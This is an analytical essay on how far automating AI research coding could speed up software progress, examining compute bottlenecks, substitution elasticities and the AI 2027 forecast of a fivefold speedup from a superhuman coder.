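On this evidence, the most reasonable guess is that σ is near 1/2, though 1/3 is quite possible if σ falls with use. These values give a speedup of 3.2 to 3.9 in the invented laboratory, or 2.4 to 2.9 if implementation originally took only half of the time. Substitution therefore adds between a quarter and two-thirds to the speedup that Amdahl's law allows, provided there are enough chips.

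### Faster workers and more workers

The formula treats one worker who is 30 times as fast the same as 30 workers at ordinary speed. But according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan et al., 2026), better AI systems make the research workforce larger, smarter and faster, and these three gains affect progress differently.

A faster worker shortens every step of a project, including steps that can't begin until the previous one has finished. Additional workers help only with steps that can happen at the same time, and they can duplicate each other's work. Phil Trammell points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that doubling all the inputs to ordinary production at least doubles the output, because the same process can be repeated with the added inputs. But if two research teams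 do the same work, they still end up with only one algorithm.

Growth economists usually use an exponent, λ, to represent how the rate of new discoveries depends on *L*, the amount of research labour working at one time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a growth model whose usual form makes the rate proportional to *L*^λ, though they don't assume that λ is constant. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. If λ is 1/2, doubling them multiplies the rate by 1.4, and having 30 times as many multiplies it by 5.5. The paper treats experiment compute as a separate input and reports that the evidence on how well labour can replace it is inconclusive.

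Suppose the invented laboratory gets 30 AI engineers working at ordinary speed for every human engineer, and implementation has diminishing returns with λ = 1/2. Implementation then becomes 5.5 times as productive rather than 30 times. At σ = 1/2, the overall speedup falls from 3.9 to 2.3.

Coordination is one reason for such losses. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, a software engineering rule that adding people to a late project increases the communication burden with the square of the team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and 20 people form 190. The paper argues that adding agents doesn't help with a novel task, because the work has to wait while one person thinks it through step by step. The laboratory can still use the agents to take on a larger number of routine problems in the same time.

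Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks the exponent overstates progress when research effort grows very quickly. With any fixed λ above zero, a large enough workforce could make progress at any speed. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do that within ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test improvements, probably several times over. He therefore proposes capping useful research effort at the amount that existing tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together.

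Trammell sees two sources of the cap in AI research. Training runs consist partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs but don't shorten each run. Researchers also have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Better tools can raise the cap. His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents so that one project can use more computing power.

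AI workers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs, so Trammell considers a large one-time jump possible when machines replace human researchers. But copies of one model tend to think alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

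Some cap almost certainly exists, but nobody knows how high it is. Trammell thinks that, in the past, most fields were held back more by a lack of researchers than by a lack of ways to coordinate them. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period and recording the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

When people still choose the directions, implementation should be easy to divide, since separate agents can code separate experiments without talking to each other. The illustration with λ = 1/2 is therefore probably too pessimistic about coding. People are the tighter limit, because choosing directions includes dividing the research programme into experiments that don't overlap. If ten researchers can each keep track of 20 experiments, the laboratory can make good use of only 200 experiments at a time,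 even if it could run thousands of agents.

Reassigning engineers to choose directions raises that number, but it does so by adding parallel effort. When implementation is automated, a researcher who used to code her own experiments finishes each project sooner and can use each result to choose the next. Fifty engineers who start choosing directions alongside her don't speed up this sequence, and some will pick experiments that she or a colleague would have picked anyway.

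## How far does a fixed supply of computing power limit the gain?

The speedups given so far depend on the laboratory having enough chips for all the extra experiments. Finding out whether an idea works still requires training a model, which takes the same number of calculations whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips for experiments, and each test of a sparse attention variant uses 100 of them for a week. The laboratory can run ten tests a week. If its engineers could write code for only five, half the chips would sit idle, and automating the coding could double the number of tests. If they could already write code for ten, automation would only lengthen the queue for chips. Laboratories seem to be closer to the second case. One of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) described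 a backlog of experiments already waiting for computing power.

Automating implementation doesn't make a test much cheaper either. Running a test on 100 chips for a week costs about $34,000 at $2 per chip-hour, roughly the going rate for Nvidia's H100 chip. If the code would have taken an engineer a week to write, at a cost of $10,000, getting it for free lowers the total cost of the test by less than a quarter.

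### Where the chips go

A laboratory would not find many chips to take from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running its models for customers. Of the research and development money, about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, basic research, and models that OpenAI never released.

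So about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing budget went to exploratory work of this kind. If the company had trained no final models and served no customers, it would have had only about 1.5 times as much computing power for exploration. These figures are approximate because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year, and because Epoch AI had to guess how the company spread its research costs over time.

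Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual by examining two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated how many calculations the companies' released models had required and converted these into dollars. Final training runs took 22.6% of research computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. None of the three fits Kokotajlo and Lifland's picture of a laboratory that puts most of its chips into one big training run.

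Spending on experiments overstates how much computation they perform, because chips sit idle more often between experiments, during debugging and after failed jobs than during a final training run. Better implementation could recover some of this idle time, but not the time chips spend running the experiments.

The supply of chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. This growth doesn't raise the progress multiplier, because the comparison laboratory without AI would get the same chips. The supply therefore counts as fixed here.

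### A model with two inputs

The task model combined different kinds of work. To include chips, economists treat all research labour as one input, *L*, and experiment compute as another, *K*. With both set to 1 at today's levels, the pace of software progress is

pace = (*β* *L*^*r* + (1 − *β*) *K*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ measures how easily labour can replace compute, not how easily code can replace human judgement. The weight *β* measures how much labour matters at the starting point. If a laboratory divides its research budget well, *β* is the share it spends on people, so a laboratory that spends $3 on experiment compute for every $1 on researchers has a *β* of 0.25. The exponents differ from those in the task model because engineers can move their hours between tasks but can't convert them into compute.

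When σ = 1, a case economists call Cobb-Douglas, the formula becomes *L*^*β* × *K*^(1−*β*). With compute fixed and *β* = 0.25, ten times the labour multiplies the pace by 10^0.25, or about 1.8. To make progress ten times as fast, the laboratory would need 10,000 times the labour.

| σ between labour and compute | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | no limit |
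| 0.87 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

At σ = 0.87, *r* is about −0.15. With unlimited labour only the compute term remains, so the pace can't exceed 0.75^(−1/0.15), or about 6.8. Near σ = 0, extra labour barely raises the pace.

Setting σ to 1 or 0.87 gives similar results for ten times the labour but completely different results for an unlimited workforce. This makes σ hard to measure, since no laboratory has ever multiplied its workforce by 1,000 while keeping the same chips.

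### Opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what laboratories bought. Over the past decade, the price of a calculation has fallen steeply compared with researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying far more computing power per researcher, so the size of that response gives σ.

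They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database. Pay came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They used chip rental rates as the price of compute. They then measured how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as the price of compute changed relative to pay, allowing for permanent differences between the companies.

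The estimated σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour replaces compute easily. With *β* = 0.25, ten times the labour would make progress 2.6 times as fast, and 100 times the labour almost 14 times as fast.

But this version of the model treats a calculation in 2024 as equal to a calculation in 2014. AI models have grown enormously since 2014, and an experiment large enough to be informative about a model then may be too small to reveal much about a current one. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated another version, in which the second input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest models. They calculated this number as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is just as informative as a full-size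 one, the laboratory can run 1,000 times as many.

In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result reversed because each calculation became cheaper while a frontier experiment, which needs ever more calculations, became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay. Whether labs replaced the input that was getting more expensive or kept buying it therefore depends on whether researchers need calculations or frontier experiments.

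How far computing power limits the gain depends heavily on how large an experiment must be to be useful. The $4.5 billion left in OpenAI's 2024 budget after final training runs would have paid for nine experiments at about $500 million each, the total cost of those final runs. It would also have paid for about 900 experiments at $5 million each, or 9,000 at $500,000. Fast coders would have plenty of work at a laboratory that could learn from the smallest of these experiments, but very little at one that needed full-sized runs.

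The second estimate rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in this ratio would not matter, but a ratio that changed over time could make the frontier estimate badly wrong, as they acknowledge. The assumption also keeps the number of full-sized experiments constant in their data. Once they hold training compute constant, research compute is constant too, so relative prices can explain only changes in headcount, and the estimate of zero mostly reflects hiring.

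The first estimate is less certain than its standard error suggests. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way, their estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1. With *β* = 0.25, it would cap the pace at about 11 times the original. For 2020 onwards they got 1.49, with a standard error twice as large as before. Their work shows that σ could be above 1 and where the disagreement lies, but it doesn't settle the value.

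### The case that compute limits progress late

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argues that scarce compute would probably not hold back automated research until it was already going very fast. He starts from an objection by researchers at Epoch AI. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.7. If σ were the same for labour and compute in AI research, and the two had equal weights, even unlimited labour could make software progress only about six times as fast.

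Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to automated AI research. In the data behind those estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by only a factor of about two, while automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates describe what happens when a company hires more workers, but not when its workers think faster or better. They also tend to rise when economists look at longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast AI workers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

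He also estimates σ by working backwards from how much an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress with today's chips. He finds a limit below tenfold implausible, and even 30-fold seems too low to him. With equal weights, a limit above 30 implies a σ between about 0.83 and 1. He says the exact value within this range makes little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude.

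This reasoning derives its number from an intuition about the maximum speed, so it can't serve as independent evidence for that speed. It also depends heavily on giving labour and compute equal weights. At σ = 0.87, equal weights give a ceiling of 102, while a labour weight of β = 0.25 gives a ceiling of 6.8, even though labour and compute replace each other equally easily in both cases. Someone who shares Davidson's intuition but gives labour a weight of 0.25 would need a σ of at least 0.89 to allow a tenfold speedup.

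Davidson's position on frontier experiments conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's second model. He argues that better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. If training a model of a given quality takes half as many calculations, a laboratory can test twice as many such models. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this gain disappears because better algorithms also make the largest models more capable, and the models tested in experiments have to improve with them.

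Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of the laboratory's compute. Davidson also argues that if progress required experiments near full size, it should have slowed already. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than it used to, yet algorithms have kept improving.

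The historical argument is a serious problem for a σ near zero. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the number of full-sized experiments stays constant while the companies hire many more people. If labour and experiments were useful only in fixed proportions, most of the new hires would have contributed nothing to research, and the companies would have been slow to notice this.

But the argument doesn't show that progress would continue if compute stopped growing, because larger machines may have made new discoveries possible. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3, but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory limited to models of that size could have tested the method many times and concluded it was useless. The Transformer's growing advantage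 over the LSTM is also evidence that some discoveries depend on larger machines.

A σ somewhat below 1 therefore seems more likely than either of Whitfill and Wu's main estimates. Davidson himself gives only a 10–40% chance that, despite limited compute, software alone could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. That forecast concerns AI that does all of the research, including choosing better experiments. When AI only writes and runs the code, his argument from smarter workers no longer applies, which removes much of the case for a very high ceiling.

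### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 forum post, approaches the same problem without estimating σ. It uses how much a laboratory would lose if its staff became slower and fewer to judge how much it would gain if they became faster and more numerous.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
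| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading laboratory | Typical mix for a leading laboratory | As good as the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp stands for a laboratory with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person. To them, a calendar year lasts 50 years and the chips run 50 times as slowly. Companies with more time therefore get fewer chips, so that all three can do the same total amount of computing and differ only in labour. The comparison leaves out the practical problem of finishing a long training run within SlowCorp's single week.

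The author guesses that NormalCorp could match everything SlowCorp achieves in at most a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies working time by 50 again, adds even more workers and improves their quality, so it should bring at least a tenfold gain. The author's best guess is 20. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to do badly but AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why adding labour stops helping at exactly the amount today's laboratories happen to have.

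Diminishing returns provide one such explanation. A farmer with a hundredth of her usual water loses most of her wheat, but 100 times the usual amount barely increases her harvest. The author replies that compute for AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012, so today's mix of people and chips is unlikely to be special. Commenters objected that this growth was gradual, so laboratories had time to adapt. One noted that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each employee and no established way of using them. In a world that had always had so few researchers, companies would have automated much more of their experimentation, and SlowCorp would do better than it first seems.

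Others argued that if frontier experiments are the scarce input, growth in total compute over the past decade is weak evidence about how much compute limits progress, because the number of these experiments did not grow. One commenter guessed, without first-hand knowledge, that companies test new training methods at no less than about a hundredth of the final scale. The author suggested that a laboratory could aim for a smaller final model, so that experiments near its size would need less compute. Giving up a factor of 1,000 in training compute would set the laboratory back a little over four years of ordinary algorithmic progress, which very fast researchers might soon make up. Because a laboratory can choose this trade, the limit on frontier experiments is less strict than a σ near zero implies, though the trade is a poor one if progress is only twice as fast as usual.

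The comparison between the companies works only because everything people do speeds up or slows down together, so it fails when automation covers only part of the work. In the laboratory where implementation takes 30 days of a 50-day project, making implementation 30 times as slow would stretch the project to 920 days, more than 18 times its normal length, but making it 30 times as fast would speed up the project only 2.4 times. The harm very slow coders would do to a company therefore doesn't show that very fast coders would help it nearly as much.

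### Asking researchers

Kokotajlo and Lifland collected informal evidence on how much researchers depend on compute. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, they asked how much faster people's research would go with ten times as much compute. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times the speed, towards the upper end of that range. Six AI safety researchers answered a similar poll on Slack. Their median answers were 1.18 times the speed with ten times the compute and 0.6 times the speed with a tenth of it.

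In the Slack poll, losing compute hurts more than gaining it helps, as the two-input model predicts when σ is below 1. The two medians fit a σ of about 0.6 and a weight on compute of only about 0.12, but six respondents are far too few for these estimates to be reliable. Safety research also often needs less compute than work on the most capable models, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the second median and assumed that researchers at leading laboratories would work at 40% of their normal speed with a tenth of the compute. The 40% is therefore their own judgement, informed by the polls, rather than a median of the responses.

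Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from the 40% figure to estimate what would happen if everyone at a leading laboratory worked 30 times as fast. Each person would have a thirtieth as much compute per hour of accelerated work. They supposed that this would cut progress per accelerated hour to 22% of normal. Overall progress would then be 30 times 22%, or 6.6 times as fast as normal, which they round to 7.

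In Cobb-Douglas terms, their 40% implies an exponent of about 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour, so labour's exponent is more than double the 0.25 in the illustration. If the compute exponent stayed at 0.4, a thirtyfold cut in compute would leave research at 26% of normal speed. Their estimate is 22%, which implies that deeper cuts do slightly more damage than a constant exponent would predict.

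In interviews for Forethought in March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a more extreme case. Each person at their company would be replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills, all working 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much labour. The company's compute would keep growing at the usual rate, and running the copies would not use any of it. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run.

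| Researcher | Ordinary progress, and how long it would take with the copies | Implied speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4–5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2–2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3–4 | 10; 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1–2 | 3; 5–10 |

The fourth researcher expected quick gains at first, then a much slower pace, while the first and fifth expected the speedup to grow. The researchers also disagreed about individual improvements, with estimates of how much faster experiments would finish without bugs ranging from 5% to five times. Several said the gains would be larger for small experiments, where writing the code takes most of the effort, than for large ones, which researchers have usually debugged at a smaller scale first.

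Kokotajlo and Lifland put the typical answer at about 5, using an average that limits the influence of the highest estimates. They doubled this to get a software multiplier of about 10, because the question was about overall AI progress and about half of that comes from more compute. If 900 times the labour makes software progress ten times as fast, labour's exponent is about one-third. This exponent includes losses from copies duplicating each other's work, so it probably understates the benefit of speed alone.

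The interviewers recruited all five people through their professional networks and considered them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The answers also predate capable coding agents. Still, even people who expected AI to advance quickly thought 900 times as much labour would help so little.

A laboratory that automates only implementation gets a much smaller boost than any of these scenarios. The task model put its gain in combined research labour at between 2.4 and 3.9 times, assuming enough chips. With chips fixed, the gain in software progress depends mainly on labour's exponent:

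- An exponent of 0.25, as in the illustration, gives a multiplier of 1.2 to 1.4.
- One-third, from the interviews, gives 1.3 to 1.6.
- The 0.6 implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's reading of the polls gives 1.7 to 2.3.

For gains this small, a σ of 0.87 gives nearly the same result as a σ of 1. With an exponent of 0.25 and 3.9 times the labour, the multiplier is 1.37 if σ is 0.87 and 1.41 if σ is 1. A σ near zero would still eliminate almost all of the gain, but the history of AI research makes that unlikely. A multiplier of around 1.5 therefore seems most reasonable if experiments need as much compute as they do now. To reach a multiplier of 5, a superhuman coder would have to get considerably more progress out of each chip, for example by catching bugs before a run starts or by finding smaller experiments that answer the same question.

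## How did AI 2027 reach a fivefold speedup from a superhuman coder?

In the takeoff forecast they published with AI 2027 in April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would speed up software progress fivefold, almost entirely because the laboratory would get more out of the chips it already has. They call the number a guess and warn that the true figure could be much higher or lower. They built it from five smaller guesses, which are easier to examine.

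### The two milestones

A company has a superhuman coder once 5% of its computing power could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent doing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The 5% is roughly the share Kokotajlo and Lifland expected companies to use for automated research by then. Speed is measured by the time taken to finish a task, excluding hours spent waiting for a training run. If the best coder needs 30 hours to implement an experiment, an agent has to do it in one. The agents must also be 30 times as fast as other top coders at those coders' own specialities. The tasks don't include coming up with experiments or ranking them.

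In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety, Lifland explained that an AI is a superhuman coder if the company would be just as happy with it as with 30 copies of every coder on its staff, each sped up 30-fold. Those copies would provide 900 times the coding labour.

A superhuman AI researcher has to meet the same requirements across the best human researcher's whole job, including choosing directions. Kokotajlo and Lifland illustrate the scale with AI 2027's fictional leading company, which has the equivalent of about ten million H100 chips in 2027. They estimate that 5% of its computing power could run 200,000 copies of such a model, which together would do the work of 50,000 researchers, each 30 times as fast as the best human.

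Some readers found the boundaries of these jobs unclear. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* was startled to learn that the superhuman researcher might have to beat people at almost everything except vision. One of the forecasters replied that they meant the job to cover everything researchers and engineers at these companies currently do to make AI better at AI research.

Coding is part of research, so by definition an AI can't become a superhuman researcher before it is a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast a gap between the two milestones because coding has more training data than research judgement and is easier to check. During that gap, they picture elite human scientists directing large teams of agents that quickly carry out their plans.

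The first superhuman coder would probably have some research taste of its own. In *Timelines Forecast*, the companion forecast of when the coder will arrive, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) expect its taste to be at least as good as the median researcher's at a leading company. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume only the 25th percentile in one of their calculations. They leave the coder's taste out of the fivefold estimate and mention it as a reason the true figure might be higher. The estimate therefore fits a laboratory where people make all the research decisions.

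### Five guesses

Kokotajlo and Lifland put the speedup in coding at about 100-fold, above the 30-fold minimum in the definition of a superhuman coder, because the agents far outnumber the human coders and each is as good as the best of them. They then ask what a laboratory would do differently if writing code took almost no time, and guess a range for how much each change would speed up research, rather than adding up the hours saved.

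| Change | Guessed speedup | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5–3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2–2 | 1.55 |
| Less waste | 1.2–2 | 1.55 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1–1.5 | 1.28 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8–1 | 0.89 |
| All five multiplied | | 5.8 |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the two ends multiplied together, which is the natural middle for numbers that multiply.

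Flexible prioritisation means moving chips to whichever project matters most. A laboratory normally divides its chips among several teams because one team can't keep them all busy. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's example, the most valuable team has 20% of the chips. If the laboratory gave that team all the chips, its project would go only about 1.5 times as fast, because there would be little useful to run on them while the team wrote code. With a superhuman coder, the team could launch each experiment soon after the last one finished, and they expect its project would go nearly five times as fast.

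This leaves out the time people take to think. Suppose the project takes 100 days, and training runs finish in proportion to the number of chips. If five times the chips would make the project 1.5 times as fast, runs must take about 42 of those days and the team's own work the other 58. If coding is 60% of the team's work, as in the invented laboratory, a superhuman coder removes 35 days and leaves 23 days of analysis and planning. The project now takes 65 days on its usual share of the chips. Giving the team all of the chips cuts the runs from 42 days to 8, which makes the team about twice as fast, not five times as fast.

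Concentrating the chips doesn't give the laboratory more experiments either, because the favoured team gains runs that other teams lose. Progress rises only if the favoured team's experiments are more useful than the ones they displace, or if researchers learn more by running experiments one after another, each informed by the last, than by running several at once. If all of the gain came from picking better projects, a factor of 2.1 would mean that the average chip-hour now produces less than half the progress it would on the best project. That may be true, but people have to know which project is best, so the biggest item in the forecast depends on human research taste.

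The argument for smaller experiments is that they need about as much code as large ones. When engineers are scarce, it makes sense to run the large experiment, which gives a firmer answer for the same coding effort. Several small ones can be more useful if code takes almost no effort to produce and chips are scarce. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect laboratories to shift towards research that needs few chips, such as building elaborate scaffolds (software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks). They accept that some research loses most of its value at small scale.

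However, researchers were queuing for chips before coding agents arrived, so laboratories already had a reason to keep experiments small. Choosing a small test that will still answer the question also takes judgement that a superhuman coder need not have. The lower end of this range seems a safer estimate than the upper end.

Agents could reduce waste by checking for bugs before every run, monitoring the run, fixing some faults immediately and stopping it once the outcome is clear. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, even medium-sized experiments at leading companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. Agents could also rewrite code so that the chips spend less time idle. A factor of 1.55 would mean that agents could recover about 35% of the computing power spent on experiments, and a factor of 2 would mean they could recover half. The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed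 so widely about how much is lost to bugs that their answers neither support these figures nor rule them out.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect only a small gain from fancier experiments, which take more code because they test more variables at once or rule out more rival explanations. The last factor is a penalty, because copies of one model may all miss the same thing. Human engineers have different blind spots, so one who is stuck can ask a colleague to take a fresh look. The copies can still ask a person.

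None of the five factors counts the hours that fast coding saves. The first three, which concern how the laboratory uses its chips, already multiply to 5.1, and more elaborate experiments get more information out of each run. Fast coding matters because it makes these changes possible or worthwhile. The forecast can therefore exceed the limit that Amdahl's law sets for a laboratory that keeps doing the same experiments in the same way. The fivefold speedup also depends on how well a laboratory reorganises itself, and one that bought the agents but changed nothing else would get much less.

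### Multiplying the guesses

Kokotajlo and Lifland entered the ranges into Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with uncertain numbers. It gave a speedup of 5.8 times, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, though they say their real uncertainty is wider. They settled on 5 after listing considerations on both sides. Coders could raise the figure by building richer training tasks for new models, but thinking and planning might lower it by holding projects up sooner than expected.

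The interval is narrow because it is calculated as if the five guesses were independent, so an overestimate of one tends to offset an underestimate of another. Under that assumption, the ranges in the table reproduce the interval of 3.4 to 10 almost exactly. But two people who overestimate what automated coding can change will probably overestimate several factors at once. The product is 1.9 if every factor is at the low end of its range and 18 if every factor is at the high end.

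The factors also overlap. Once a laboratory has shrunk an experiment to a tenth of its size, stopping it early saves only a tenth as much compute. Testing more variables often takes more runs, which makes it harder to keep experiments small.

Kokotajlo and Lifland note evidence that multiplying separate estimates inflates the total. Forethought's five interviewees imagined having 30 fast copies of everyone at their company, then estimated both the overall speedup and the gains from individual improvements such as debugging, better prioritisation and smaller experiments. Their separate estimates multiply to about 14 on average, while their direct estimates of the overall speedup averaged about 5.

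Two of the forecasters' other estimates are hard to reconcile with a fivefold speedup. Lifland and Jurkovic suggest that agents which make many researchers 50% more productive might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%, because computing power also limits progress. If that relationship held for larger gains, a fivefold speedup would require all research labour to become about 100 times as productive. A superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster, but people still do the rest of the research.

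The second conflict is with Kokotajlo and Lifland's reading of the polls on computing power. That reading, combined with the task model's estimate of how much labour a coder adds, gave a multiplier of only 1.7 to 2.3 if experiments use as much compute as they do now. To reach a fivefold speedup, the laboratory would have to gain another factor of 2 to 3 by changing how it uses its chips. This is possible but would be difficult, because laboratories already have strong reasons to use their chips well.

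### The same method gives 417

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried the same approach on the superhuman AI researcher. They started with the coder's 5 and multiplied it by factors for better prioritisation (1.5–3), better-debugged and earlier-stopped experiments (1.5–3), still smaller experiments (1.5–3) and more elaborate ones (1.1–1.5). They included two factors for research taste, one for having more researchers to think about each choice (2–8) and one for each researcher being better (1.5–5). They also applied a penalty of 0.3–1 for lack of diversity. The geometric midpoints multiply to about 370, and their own calculation gave 417.

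They thought this was too high, so they made two more estimates from surveys and interviews.

| Method | Calculation | Result (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor by factor | The coder's 5, multiplied by seven further factors | 417 (130–1,900) |
| Polls and a survey | 7 for speed × 3 for numbers × 2.5 for ability × about 0.5 for lack of diversity | 26 (8–139) |
| Interviews | 5 for overall progress × 2 to convert it to software progress × 2.5 for ability | 24 (5–112) |

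The 7 is AI 2027's estimate for a laboratory where everyone works 30 times as fast with the same chips. The 3 is a guess at what 30 times as many researchers would add. The extra researchers could watch every run, debate its results, plan each experiment more carefully and pursue work that needs few chips, such as theory. The 2.5 comes from a small survey comparing the best researchers with median ones. The 5 in the interview method is the average answer from Forethought's interviewees.

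Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25 because they considered the second and third methods more reliable and were surprised that their results were so close. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods use the same 2.5 for ability and only the remaining factor of 10 was estimated independently. The second method also halves its result because the AIs are near-copies of one another. The third, based on interviews, applies no such penalty, even after replacing copies of the whole staff with researchers as good as the best. With the same penalty, the third method's result would be about 12.

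The method that produced the coder's multiplier of 5.8 also produced 417 in a case where Kokotajlo and Lifland believed the answer was 25, so it is unclear how far to trust the 5.8. They list this discrepancy as a reason to think the coder's multiplier is below their estimate. They used surveys to correct the 417 but made no separate survey-based estimate for the coder, so the 5.8 received no similar correction.

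Because the factors multiply, it makes sense to correct roughly by shrinking their product on a logarithmic scale, so that larger products shrink more. Since 25 is 417 raised to the power 0.53, the same exponent reduces 5.8 to about 2.6. The interviewees' separate and direct estimates, 14 and 5, give a slightly weaker correction, which reduces 5.8 to 2.9.

Both corrections are approximate. Kokotajlo and Lifland may have estimated the superhuman coder's factors more accurately than the superhuman researcher's, because the coder's factors describe more familiar changes. Even so, a multiplier between 2 and 3 is easier to defend than 5 when people still choose the research directions, because 5 would require a laboratory to gain substantially from every change on the list, with little overlap between the gains.

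### From coder to researcher

In AI 2027, the multiplier also determines how long people would keep choosing the research directions. To estimate this, Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagine a company that has a superhuman coder but is not allowed to use it for research. Its human staff have to build a superhuman AI researcher themselves, with a fixed number of people and chips and no training run larger than the one that produced the coder. How long that takes depends on what the coder still lacks.

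| What the coder lacks | Probability | Time with human research only (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | None |
| Skills it can learn without more computing power | 25% | 2 years (1–4) |
| Skills that take much more computing power to train | 30% | About 5 years (2–15) |
| Something that requires a scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years (2–15) |

Overall, they give a 15% chance of no gap, and otherwise a median of 4 years with an 80% range from 1.5 to 10.

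The first case could happen if great engineers and great scientists differ mainly in what they know. Both might rely on the same ability to make plans and notice when they are stuck, and a model that learned this ability from coding could apply it to research. Since models are trained on a great deal of research, they would then lack little of what a great scientist has.

In the second and third cases, the coder has never practised the right tasks. Developers would have to build new training environments, which are simulated tasks with a way of scoring the result. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest having a model manage a team of coders, replicate a paper or predict an experiment's result before it runs. Another task would be to ask a model whose training data ends six months ago which research directions have since produced breakthroughs. They concede that such tasks are hard to score reliably,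 but hope that whatever worked for coding tasks without clear tests would work again with some adjustment.

The third case takes longer because the tasks are larger. A coder might learn from medium-sized projects that would take a person months, but a researcher might have to practise running big projects for the equivalent of years. Each attempt at a big project would use far more computing power, so people would first need to find more efficient training methods.

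The last case assumes that current methods can't produce a good researcher. For example, research may require learning from very few examples, which coding doesn't, or training may need clear right answers that research can't supply. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such a problem to take years but not decades to solve. For comparison, they estimate that it took about a decade to get from AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, to EfficientZero, a later game-playing system. Such problems do get solved, but we can't predict from a few examples how long the next one will take.

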